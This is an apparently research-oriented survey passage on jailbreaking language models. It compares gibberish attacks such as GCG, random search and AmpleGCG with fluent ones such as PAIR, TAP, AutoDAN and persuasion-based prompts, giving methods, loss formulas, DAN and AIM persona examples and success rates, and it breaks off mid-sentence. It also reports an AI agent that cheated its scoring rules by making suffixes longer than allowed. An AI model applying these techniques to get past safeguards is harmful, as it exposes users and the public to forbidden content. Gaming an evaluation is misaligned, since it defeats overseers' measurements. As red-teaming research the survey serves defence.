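# Natural and unnatural jailbreak prompts: does the difference matter for threat models?

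## Jailbreaks, threat models and what "natural" means

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies that offer such models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Many also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is an input meant to get the forbidden help anyway.

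A gibberish jailbreak contains unreadable token sequences, usually because an optimising program found them by testing many combinations. A fluent jailbreak reads as ordinary language, whether a person or another AI model wrote it. Researchers tend to call the fluent kind "natural" and often discard the gibberish kind as impractical, as Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Whether they are right to discard it depends on what the attacker has to achieve and on what "natural" means.

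### How researchers count a success

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types into it. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants hostile instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent later reads while working for someone else.

The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Let P be a harmful request, τ the change that the attacker makes to it, and L the target model. The judge scores the answer L(τ(P)), returning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge returns 1.

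Studies calculate jailbreak success rates differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successes by attempts instead of requests, and counts a success only when at least four of five judges rule the answer harmful. Across the two attack families used on all three target models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

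Success rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the attacks themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier comparison on Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and the best-known gibberish attack scored 31%. The sampling method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the gibberish attack had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. On the 7B version of the same model, asking the unaltered harmful question 50 times at a high randomness setting produced a "success" on 83% of requests. These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that answers with some randomness.

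Judges also make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. This bears directly on comparisons between gibberish and fluent attacks. An unreadable suffix may confuse the target into a rambling, made-up answer that the judge mistakes for compliance, which would flatter the gibberish attack. Few papers would notice, because few check their judges; Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did so against 596 answers that people had labelled.

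### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and constraints. For a jailbreak, the goal is to get harmful and relevant answers to some set of requests, and a careful threat model specifies which requests.

At one extreme of access, a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the probabilities of the output. At the other, a black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. Knowledge is partly separate from access, since an attacker without the weights may still know which defence is in place. An attack redesigned to get around a known defence is called an adaptive attack.

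Budget covers queries, computing power and the hours of skilled people. It is easy to leave out, and leaving it out favours the defender. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that a defence often looks stronger than it is when its makers test it only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. In the paper's tests, a strong attack chosen for each of 12 well-known defences broke every one, fully or substantially.

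That leaves constraints on the input, which differ between published threat models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) assumes a black-box attacker who may send one message or several, doesn't know what defence is running, and uses publicly circulating prompts without tuning them. The paper studies fluent prompts, but its threat model doesn't require fluency. Boreiko and colleagues allow white-box access and measure the attacker's budget in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Their attacker gets a single message and cannot change the developer's instructions to the model. They also make naturalness a requirement, since every short stretch of the prompt must exceed a minimum statistical likelihood, set low enough that 99.9% of real text would pass.

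### Why attacks on images had to be invisible

The idea that an attack should look normal came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network misclassify a picture by applying a "hardly perceptible perturbation", found by maximising the network's error. The same perturbation could also work on a second network trained on different pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the changes as small but deliberately worst-case, and noted that the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to the eye, although the network labels only one of them correctly.

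Researchers formalized this as a search problem. Given a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, within a fixed size limit ε, that makes the classifier label x + δ as something other than y. A common limit is 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the brightness range.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an attack on a classifier is interesting only if the right answer stays the same. Anyone can change the label by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Limiting the size of the change was a rough way of guaranteeing that the picture still showed a cat. With jailbreaks, the model should never produce the harmful answer, whatever the input, so there is no original prompt that the attack must resemble.

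The rule had critics even for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by how constrained their inputs are. In the strictest case, a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright detector has more freedom, because viewers will tolerate odd cropping to watch the fight for free. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room needs a sound that arouses no suspicion. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attack had to meet the strictest condition, and found no compelling case. They also noted that knocking over a stop sign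 is easier than fooling self-driving cars with subtle marks on it, a much-discussed attack.

A direct jailbreak belongs towards the loose end of that range because the attacker writes the whole prompt and the user is complicit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, concluded early that with a malicious user "there is no need for the attack to be 'stealthy'", though a third party who plants text for somebody else's assistant may face stricter constraints. They made no effort to keep their own attacks meaningful. A direct jailbreak doesn't have to fool a person, at least until someone reviews the logs, but it may have to fool a piece of software.

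### Three meanings of "natural"

Writers on jailbreaks use "natural" for at least three properties and often substitute one for another. Boreiko and colleagues, summarising the field's habits, describe fluency as "readability, stealthiness, human-likeness", as though these were synonyms.

"Natural" can mean that a prompt's wording is statistically likely. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so a higher perplexity means a less natural text. *One Leak Away* (2025) counts a prompt as linguistically natural if its perplexity under a Llama 2 model is below 150, a test that involves no human reader. "Natural" can also mean readable, so that a person can make sense of the words. A third meaning is plausible, so that a reader who understood the prompt would take it for an innocent request.

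A prompt can be likely under a language model, readable to a person or innocent in purpose without being all three. One nonsense syllable repeated five hundred times has low perplexity, because a language model predicts each repetition with near certainty after the first few, but there is nothing to read. A friend can read a hurried text message with most of its vowels missing, even though a language model assigns its letter sequences low probability. A programmer who pastes in a page of hexadecimal digits from a crashed program and asks what went wrong has an innocent purpose, but the prompt is neither likely nor readable. Someone who asks in plain English how to rob a neighbour has written a likely, readable prompt that no reviewer would consider innocent.

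NIST describes an attack that is hard to place in these categories. A chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word, but gave the harmful information when the user drew the word with keyboard characters. A person can read the drawn word at a glance and would take both prompts to mean the same thing, but no line of the drawing contains a word.

Plausibility is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on how much an observer sees. Pratap and colleagues note that an attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages, each harmless alone, so that the intent shows only in the whole conversation. They call a prompt "semantic" when its perplexity is in the ordinary range and no short piece of it carries the attack, and they say that such prompts resemble benign queries. This is true of the statistical traces that the defences in their study look for, but it is much less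 clear that the prompts would look benign to a human reader. For example, a role-play prompt that announces a character with no safety rules is fluent but conspicuous.

In *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, Das, Raff and colleagues (2024) treat the last two meanings as one. They argue that human reviewers easily spot nonsense strings, so a sophisticated attacker would prefer readable prompts that "appear innocuous upon inspection". This assumes that someone inspects the prompt, but in a direct jailbreak the model may answer before anyone does. Their own prompts also surround an openly criminal request with a film synopsis and a readable extra sentence, so an inspector who could read the prompt would notice the request.

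### How a prompt looks and how someone made it

Humans and machines can both produce fluent prompts and gibberish, but people may also take "natural" to mean that fluent prompts come from humans and gibberish from machines. The table gives one known method for each combination. "Optimised" here means that a program searched for the prompt, using feedback on what worked.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
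|---|---|---|
| **Optimised** | Text from an attacker model (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) | Optimised suffix (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) |
| **Handwritten** | Role-play (the "AIM" persona) | Cipher (a request in Morse code) |

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard gibberish attack. It uses white-box gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin its reply with agreement when the string is placed after a harmful request. Tree of Attacks with Pruning produces readable text with a different method. As *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) summarises it, an attacker model (a language model that writes jailbreaks) proposes many candidate prompts, develops the promising branches and drops the rest. The same paper points to a catalogue of role-play and similar prompts that ordinary users wrote without access to gradients. A widely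 circulated prompt of this kind is AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", which *TERM* (2026) describes as an instruction to act as an unfiltered and amoral assistant.

Many jailbreaks fall into the remaining cell, handwritten and unreadable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguise the input and output with ciphers. None needs a language model to construct it. NIST explains that encodings can work because the text lies outside the model's safety training but within what the model has learned to understand. Ciphered text looks like gibberish, but anyone with the key can decode it, so findings about optimised suffixes may not apply to it.

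Sources disagree about how to classify some methods. Pratap and colleagues group GCG with AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated variation and selection, and with PAIR, which uses an attacker model to write persuasive prompts for the target, because they say all three produce statistically odd strings. *TERM* describes AutoDAN's prompts as readable, and Boreiko and colleagues classify PAIR as low-perplexity by design. These two descriptions are better supported if prompts are sorted by appearance. Many real prompts fit more than one category. For example, one attack that Boreiko and colleagues test places an optimised suffix inside a handwritten frame.

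Whether a threat model should require jailbreak prompts to look natural depends on four questions. The first is whether a filter that takes little compute can stop gibberish without troubling honest users. If it can, attackers have to write fluently even though no person is reading. The second is whether attacks transfer, meaning that they succeed on models they were not developed on. Gradient search needs the weights, so an attacker who wants to use it against a closed model must find the string on another model and hope that it carries over. The third is which kinds of jailbreak people outside laboratories choose. The fourth is whether a model that resists fluent attacks also resists gibberish. If it does, a developer can test with one kind and learn about both. If it does not, a threat model that admits only natural prompts will miss failures that an attacker can find.

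## How gibberish attacks are optimised

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore measure how likely a compliant reply is and keep adjusting the prompt to make it more likely. GCG does this by changing one token at a time. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, when automatic searches had mostly failed to break chat models.

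### One step of GCG

The attacker adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and picks an opening for the reply in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request's own words. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to answer. Repeating the request keeps the search for a suffix on topic. If the opening were only "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would score well.

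For a request x, a suffix s and a target y made of tokens y₁ to y_H, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

A lower loss means a likelier opening. With natural logarithms, a loss of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%.

Tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can, so each change to the suffix has to replace a whole token. Testing every replacement would be slow, because with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single step would need 640,000 runs of the model. GCG uses gradients to reduce the number of runs. Inside the model, each token starts as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a 1 in that token's entry. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if any other token took the position.

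The estimate is crude because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete swap. GCG uses it only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then picks a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose the suffix is "lamp seven of", the loss is 4.0, and the shortlist has two tokens per position. The attacker tests four of the six possible swaps.

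| Position | Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp → river | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | lamp → ( | 3.1 | not tested |
| 2 | seven → ]] | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | seven → blue | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | of → Tuesday | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | of → == | 3.7 | not tested |

The brackets were predicted to lower the loss most, but they raised it when tested. "Tuesday" gives the lowest tested loss, so the suffix becomes "lamp seven Tuesday" and the probability of the target opening rises from 1.8% to 5.5%. The next step computes new gradients for all three positions, because each token's effect depends on its neighbours.

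Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes and tested 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Their method, GCG, considers every position at once, while an older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Considering every position helped a lot on harder tasks. When the goal was to make Llama 2 7B output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

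To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests, bringing in a new request once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests for Llama 2 7B, and on 98% for Vicuna 7B, a less guarded model. The attacker can also add up losses from several models, hoping that the suffix will work on other models too.

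### Why the result is unreadable

The loss doesn't reward fluency. In the example, the optimiser picks "Tuesday" for its effect on the reply, even though the word doesn't follow naturally from "seven".

Readable strings are also very rare. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each position. *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average perplexity of about 14 for a set of readable jailbreaks and about 2,000 for garbled ones. At 14 choices per token, there are roughly 14²⁰, or 10²³, fluent strings of 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of that length. By this rough count, only one string in 10⁶⁷ is fluent. Even if the count is wrong by a factor of many billions, a search that ignores fluency will almost never find a fluent string. An attacker who needs to get past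 a perplexity filter can add a fluency term to the loss, but this makes the search harder.

Some suffixes contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues found one that included an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it, which is close to what the loss rewards. They had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised over several requests and models together.

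### Random search and trained generators

Attackers can optimise a gibberish suffix without gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search, a method known as PRS. The template is a readable set of rules for how the model should reply. The search randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" a more probable first word of the reply. This requires the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights. OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities, which was enough. Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities, so the search could not run on Claude models directly.

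The suffix mattered much more for some models than for others. On 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the readable template alone succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Against Llama 3 8B, the template alone never succeeded, and adding a suffix found by search raised the rate to 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the suffix raised the rate from 28% to 96%, helped by starting the search for hard requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. These models are all old, but the results show that the success of such a mixed prompt can come mostly from either the template or the suffix.

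*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) starts from a flaw in GCG, which returns the suffix with the lowest loss even though a low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. Suppose a ten-token target has a total loss of 1.2, with 1.1 of it from the first token, "Sure". The rest of the target is very likely once the model has written "Sure", but "Sure" has a probability of only 33%. If "Sorry" has a probability of 60%, the model opens with a refusal and usually keeps refusing. Liao and Sun found this pattern in suffixes that had failed despite a low loss.

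They therefore kept every candidate that GCG tested. On 30 requests to Llama 2 7B, the share with at least one successful suffix rose from 20% to 77%. Extra tries and mistakes by the judge probably explain part of that rise, but the search found an average of about 12,000 apparently successful suffixes per request, too many to be explained by a few chance errors.

Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on requests paired with suffixes that had worked on them. Given a new request, it writes suffixes without a search. With 200 suffixes per request, it broke Llama 2 7B on 99 of 100 test requests in six minutes, whereas running GCG separately on each request took 122 hours. AmpleGCG's advantage is mostly speed, since 257 universal suffixes saved from one six-hour GCG run broke 94 of the 100.

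In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a successor to the original generator on about 100 times as many suffixes, and counted a success only when two judges agreed. With 100 tries per request against Llama 2 7B, this stricter count lowered the original generator's success rate from 93% to 81%. The successor reached 90% under the same count. A generator built on a model that had already learned ordinary language succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 74% for one trained from scratch. Knowledge of ordinary language therefore helps a model write effective gibberish, although the reason is unclear.

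| Method | Access to the target | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 73 minutes per request on Llama 2 7B (Liao and Sun) |
| PRS | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 queries per run, and up to ten runs |
| AmpleGCG | Replies only, if the generator learned from another model | About 4 seconds for 200 suffixes, once trained |

The last figure excludes the computing time needed to produce the training data, which came from running GCG on 445 requests. At 73 minutes each, that is about 540 hours. This work only has to be done once, and anyone who later obtains the generator can skip it. Both teams released theirs publicly.

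### Better optimisers in 2026

GCG follows a single search path, and an early swap that looks good can lead it to a region of poor suffixes. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divided the usual 500 steps among ten short searches and then continued the four most promising. When choosing between suffixes, they gave extra weight to the requests on which the attack was still failing. The success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, on a single consumer graphics card.

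In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined where the attack tokens should go. They inserted five tokens at every possible point in 50 harmful prompts, and the end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. Their method spreads the tokens over promising positions, and it raised success rates by 14% on average across several models and versions of GCG.

The success rates in these papers can be compared only within each paper, because the three teams used different test requests and judges. For a universal GCG suffix on Llama 2 7B, Zou and colleagues reported 84%, Liao and Sun reported 39%, and Xiao and colleagues reported 43.7%, which was their baseline.

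In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents redesigned the attack methods. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, had code for 33 published attacks and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They proposed a method, tested it, read the results and tried again. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safeguard classifier. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method succeeded 48% of the time and the best agent-designed method succeeded 80% of the time. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of published attacks. Late in one run, the agent started to cheat, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed.

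All the attacks in *Claudini* need gradients from the target model, but they weaken any claim that a model resists gibberish attacks if the evidence is that plain GCG failed on it.

### Why nonsense works

The loss explains why the search keeps a token, but not what the token does inside the model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They optimised each suffix for a single request, then tested it on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of them, and the strongest on 20–60%.

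Attention is the only way information passes from earlier token positions to later ones. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, almost every jailbreak failed, while blocking the suffix's other routes seldom had that effect. They also copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

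To measure the suffix's influence, they split the attention output at the last marker, Y, into contributions from each part of the prompt. The suffix's dominance score is

D = (Y_suffix · Y) / (Y · Y),

where Y_suffix is the suffix's contribution and the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors. The scores of all the parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten ones that pressed the model to agree. The harmful request itself contributed almost nothing in the later layers. One reading is that the suffix drowns out the material that would have triggered a refusal.

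Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. This accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, so other factors must matter too. Experiments that changed the attention directly are stronger evidence. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for attention to GCG's loss, the average suffix on Gemma 2 worked on 21% of requests, up from 11%. When they damped the strongest 1% of contributions to the markers, success on a set of existing attacks fell from 60% to 9%, and the model's scores on general tests dropped by at most about two points. They did not optimise those attacks against the damping, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

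Li and colleagues looked for meaning in the suffixes and noticed that replies sometimes picked up content from them. One suffix for Llama 2 13B contained the word "Scotland", and the model began its replies by promising the harmful answer followed by an explanation of Scotland. Another contained fragments about tone and format, and the model described its replies as straightforward, indifferent and a little sarcastic. Handwritten jailbreaks often use the same devices, adding a harmless second task or dictating a style.

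They then asked a language model to interpret each garbled suffix and rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary prose. With the best translator, the readable versions succeeded against GPT models 45.5 percentage points more often than the garbled originals. This is weaker evidence of hidden meaning than it seems, because the translator knew the harmful request and the purpose of the exercise, and it wrote ten versions of each prompt. A capable model might then write a good jailbreak whatever the suffix contained. The echoes in the replies are harder to dismiss, but they are selected examples and don't show how many suffixes have this effect.

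Unreadable strings can carry meaning. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search much like GCG to find garbled versions of ordinary sentences from which a model could recover the original. They then gave the garbled text to five models not used in the search and asked about invented facts it contained. The models answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for a version with shuffled words and inserted symbols. However, this search rewarded preserving a sentence's meaning, whereas GCG only rewards getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing to the request.

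The attention and meaning accounts are largely compatible. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix acts on the markers but left open what it conveys there. A readable instruction at the end of a prompt would also have to reach the reply through attention, so blocking that route would probably weaken it too. But the suffixes act on the model more strongly than clear instructions do, which would be unexpected if they worked only as garbled instructions. They also helped when the researchers had already written the agreeable opening into the reply, so their effect isn't limited to producing that opening.

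Other experiments suggest that neither account is complete. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised GCG tokens to go before the request rather than after it. These attacks often worked, and on Qwen2.5 7B they beat suffixes by 60% to 45%. Yet at most layers the model attended more to the harmful request than to the gibberish. Jeong and colleagues, however, found that positions receiving more attention tended to give a lower loss, including positions far from the end. The results don't strictly conflict, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the reply, while Jeong and colleagues measured it from the markers before the reply. But they do suggest that the pattern in Gemma 2 may be specific to suffixes.

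*Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that some tokens in a suffix can be removed without making the attack less successful. This fits either account, since the removable tokens could be noise around a meaningful fragment or around a strong trigger. *FlipJev* (2026) tests the meaning account more directly, though on models that classify documents rather than chat. Its universal suffixes changed the label on 46% of new documents, and the effect depended on particular words in a particular order, as one would expect if the models were reacting to a fixed pattern rather than to a request they understood.

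A suffix with no recoverable message can still shift a model's internal state towards concepts that researchers can name. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares this state just before the model replies, with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes strengthened features that the researchers had linked to concepts such as producing harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher, even though the harmful request before the suffix was in plain English.

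## How fluent attacks are generated automatically

A search that swaps tokens freely almost never produces readable text. Automatic methods for writing fluent jailbreaks therefore start from readable text and keep it readable as they change it. An attacker model can write the prompts, a program can recombine prompts that people wrote, or a model can rephrase the request using a list of persuasion techniques.

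### Attacker models

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses an attacker model to imitate a person who tries a prompt, reads the refusal and rephrases. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) give this model a harmful request and one of three sets of instructions, which tell it to use role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority.

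The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge marks the answer as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the mark, then writes an assessment of its progress and a new prompt. It keeps all its earlier attempts in context, while the target gets each prompt as a new conversation. The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. Chao and colleagues ran 30 loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, so one request could use up to 90 prompts.

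PAIR is a black-box attack, which means it needs only the target's replies. With the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, it succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna 13B, 73% to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4. The rate was only 4% on Llama 2 7B, and 3% and 0% on two early Claude models. Successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target, while GCG used about 256,000. Breaking Vicuna took about half a minute and cost three cents per request.

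Despite the method's name, the results suggest that variety contributes more to its success than refinement does. Most successes came in the first or second round, and very long loops did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The role-play instructions alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the example prompts from the instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, whereas removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%.

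Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open safeguard classifier, as the judge. On 100 answers labelled by experts, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and counted 7% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If those false positives were independent, 90 failed attempts would produce at least one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.93⁹⁰). The 4% result on Llama 2 shows that this didn't happen, presumably because the classifier seldom mistakes a plain refusal for compliance. The missed jailbreaks are the larger concern because PAIR's reported rates may be too low as a result.

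*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every current prompt. An evaluator model discards any that are no longer requests for the same thing as the original. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise the ten best prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

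TAP also needs only the target model's replies. On 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded on 90% against GPT-4 and 94% against GPT-4o, compared with 60% and 78% for PAIR, and it used fewer queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP needed about twice as many queries. The success rate against Llama 2 7B was again very low, at 4%.

Both additions raised the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. A version that wrote only one variation per prompt reached 48%, even when Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per request and counted a request as a success if any run worked. Without the off-topic check, the rate was 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. One reason is that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the next round and push out the useful ones.

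### Genetic search over handwritten prompts

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a handwritten jailbreak that already works on some models. It is a "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions. A language model rewords this prompt many times to create a population of readable variants. The program scores each variant with the same loss as GCG, so it needs the probability that the target model assigns to an agreeable opening. Liu and colleagues computed this probability from the model's weights, but they did not need gradients.

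In each generation, the program changes both words and sentences. It gives every word the average score of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. The best prompts then pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, the program draws prompts with probability proportional to e^(−loss), so a prompt with a loss of 1.0 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 2.0. It exchanges sentences between the drawn prompts (crossover) and has a language model reword some of the results.

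The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or when the rounds run out. A reply that passes this test can still be useless, so Liu and colleagues also asked a language model whether each answer dealt with the request. By that stricter measure, AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of 520 requests to Llama 2 7B, GCG on 43% and the original handwritten prompt on 3%. The gap between AutoDAN and GCG was much smaller on less guarded models. AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests to Vicuna 7B and GCG on 88%, while on Guanaco 7B GCG was ahead, 98% to 94%.

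AutoDAN's prompts had an average perplexity of 39 to 54 under GPT-2, a small older language model, compared with 23 for the handwritten original and 459 to 1,532 for GCG. The search therefore made the prompts somewhat less fluent, but they were still much closer to the handwritten prompt than to GCG's gibberish.

Human-written prompts remain important as starting points. When the search started from a plain instruction to answer every question, it succeeded on 28% of requests to Llama 2. Starting from the DAN prompt raised this to 42%, adding rewording by a language model raised it to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%.

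### Persuasion techniques

Ordinary users sometimes try to persuade a chatbot as they would a person. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) organizes this approach into 40 persuasion techniques, drawn from psychology, marketing and other social sciences and grouped into 13 strategies. The techniques include logical argument, expert endorsement, flattery and threats. Each has a name, a definition and a harmless example, such as persuading someone to stop smoking.

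A rewriting model combines a harmful request with a named persuasion technique to produce what Zeng and colleagues call a Persuasive Adversarial Prompt, or PAP. Safety-trained models often refuse to do this rewriting, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it. They trained the first version on only 120 rewrites of a single request, but it could also rewrite other requests.

In a broad test, GPT-3.5 received 33,600 PAPs covering 42 requests that it refused when asked plainly. Logical appeals and authority endorsements worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of harm, while threats did poorly. The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for obtaining unauthorised legal advice but much less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better.

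For a deeper test, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on 230 PAPs that had worked. They then tried one technique after another on each of 50 requests, each time in a new session, until the GPT-4 judge gave an answer the highest harm score. Like PAIR, this method needs only the target's replies. Each trial could use all 40 techniques, so ten trials could take up to 400 prompts per request. Within ten trials, the success rate was at least 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Within three, it was 68% on Llama 2 7B, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. The rates on two early Claude models were zero.

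GPT-4 was jailbroken in fewer trials than GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models understand persuasion better and are therefore easier to persuade. Two models from one company are weak evidence for this, and the Claude results suggest that training matters at least as much. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that different models are susceptible to different persuasive principles, so a ranking of techniques from GPT-3.5 may not apply to other models.

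### Comparing fluent attacks with GCG

All four papers report a fluent attack and GCG on Llama 2 7B.

| Fluent attack | Success rate | GCG's success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | 4% | 2% | Llama Guard |
| TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues) | 4% | 54% | GPT-4 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 66% | 43% | A GPT model |
| PAP, three trials (Zeng and colleagues) | 68% | 16% | GPT-4 |

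GCG's rate ranges from 2% to 54% on nominally the same target, so the attacks can't be ranked from the table. The requests and judges differed, as they did in the GCG papers. Liu and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when those instructions are strict. Zeng and colleagues allowed PAP up to 120 prompts per request and gave GCG three runs. Mehrotra and colleagues took their GCG figure from the PAIR team's results.

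The table shows that a model can resist PAIR and TAP almost completely and still be jailbroken by another automatic attack. A developer who tested Llama 2 only with attacker models of that period would have concluded it was safe.

### Fluency as a matter of degree

Optimisation and fluency can be mixed in any proportion. An attacker can search for a suffix s that minimises

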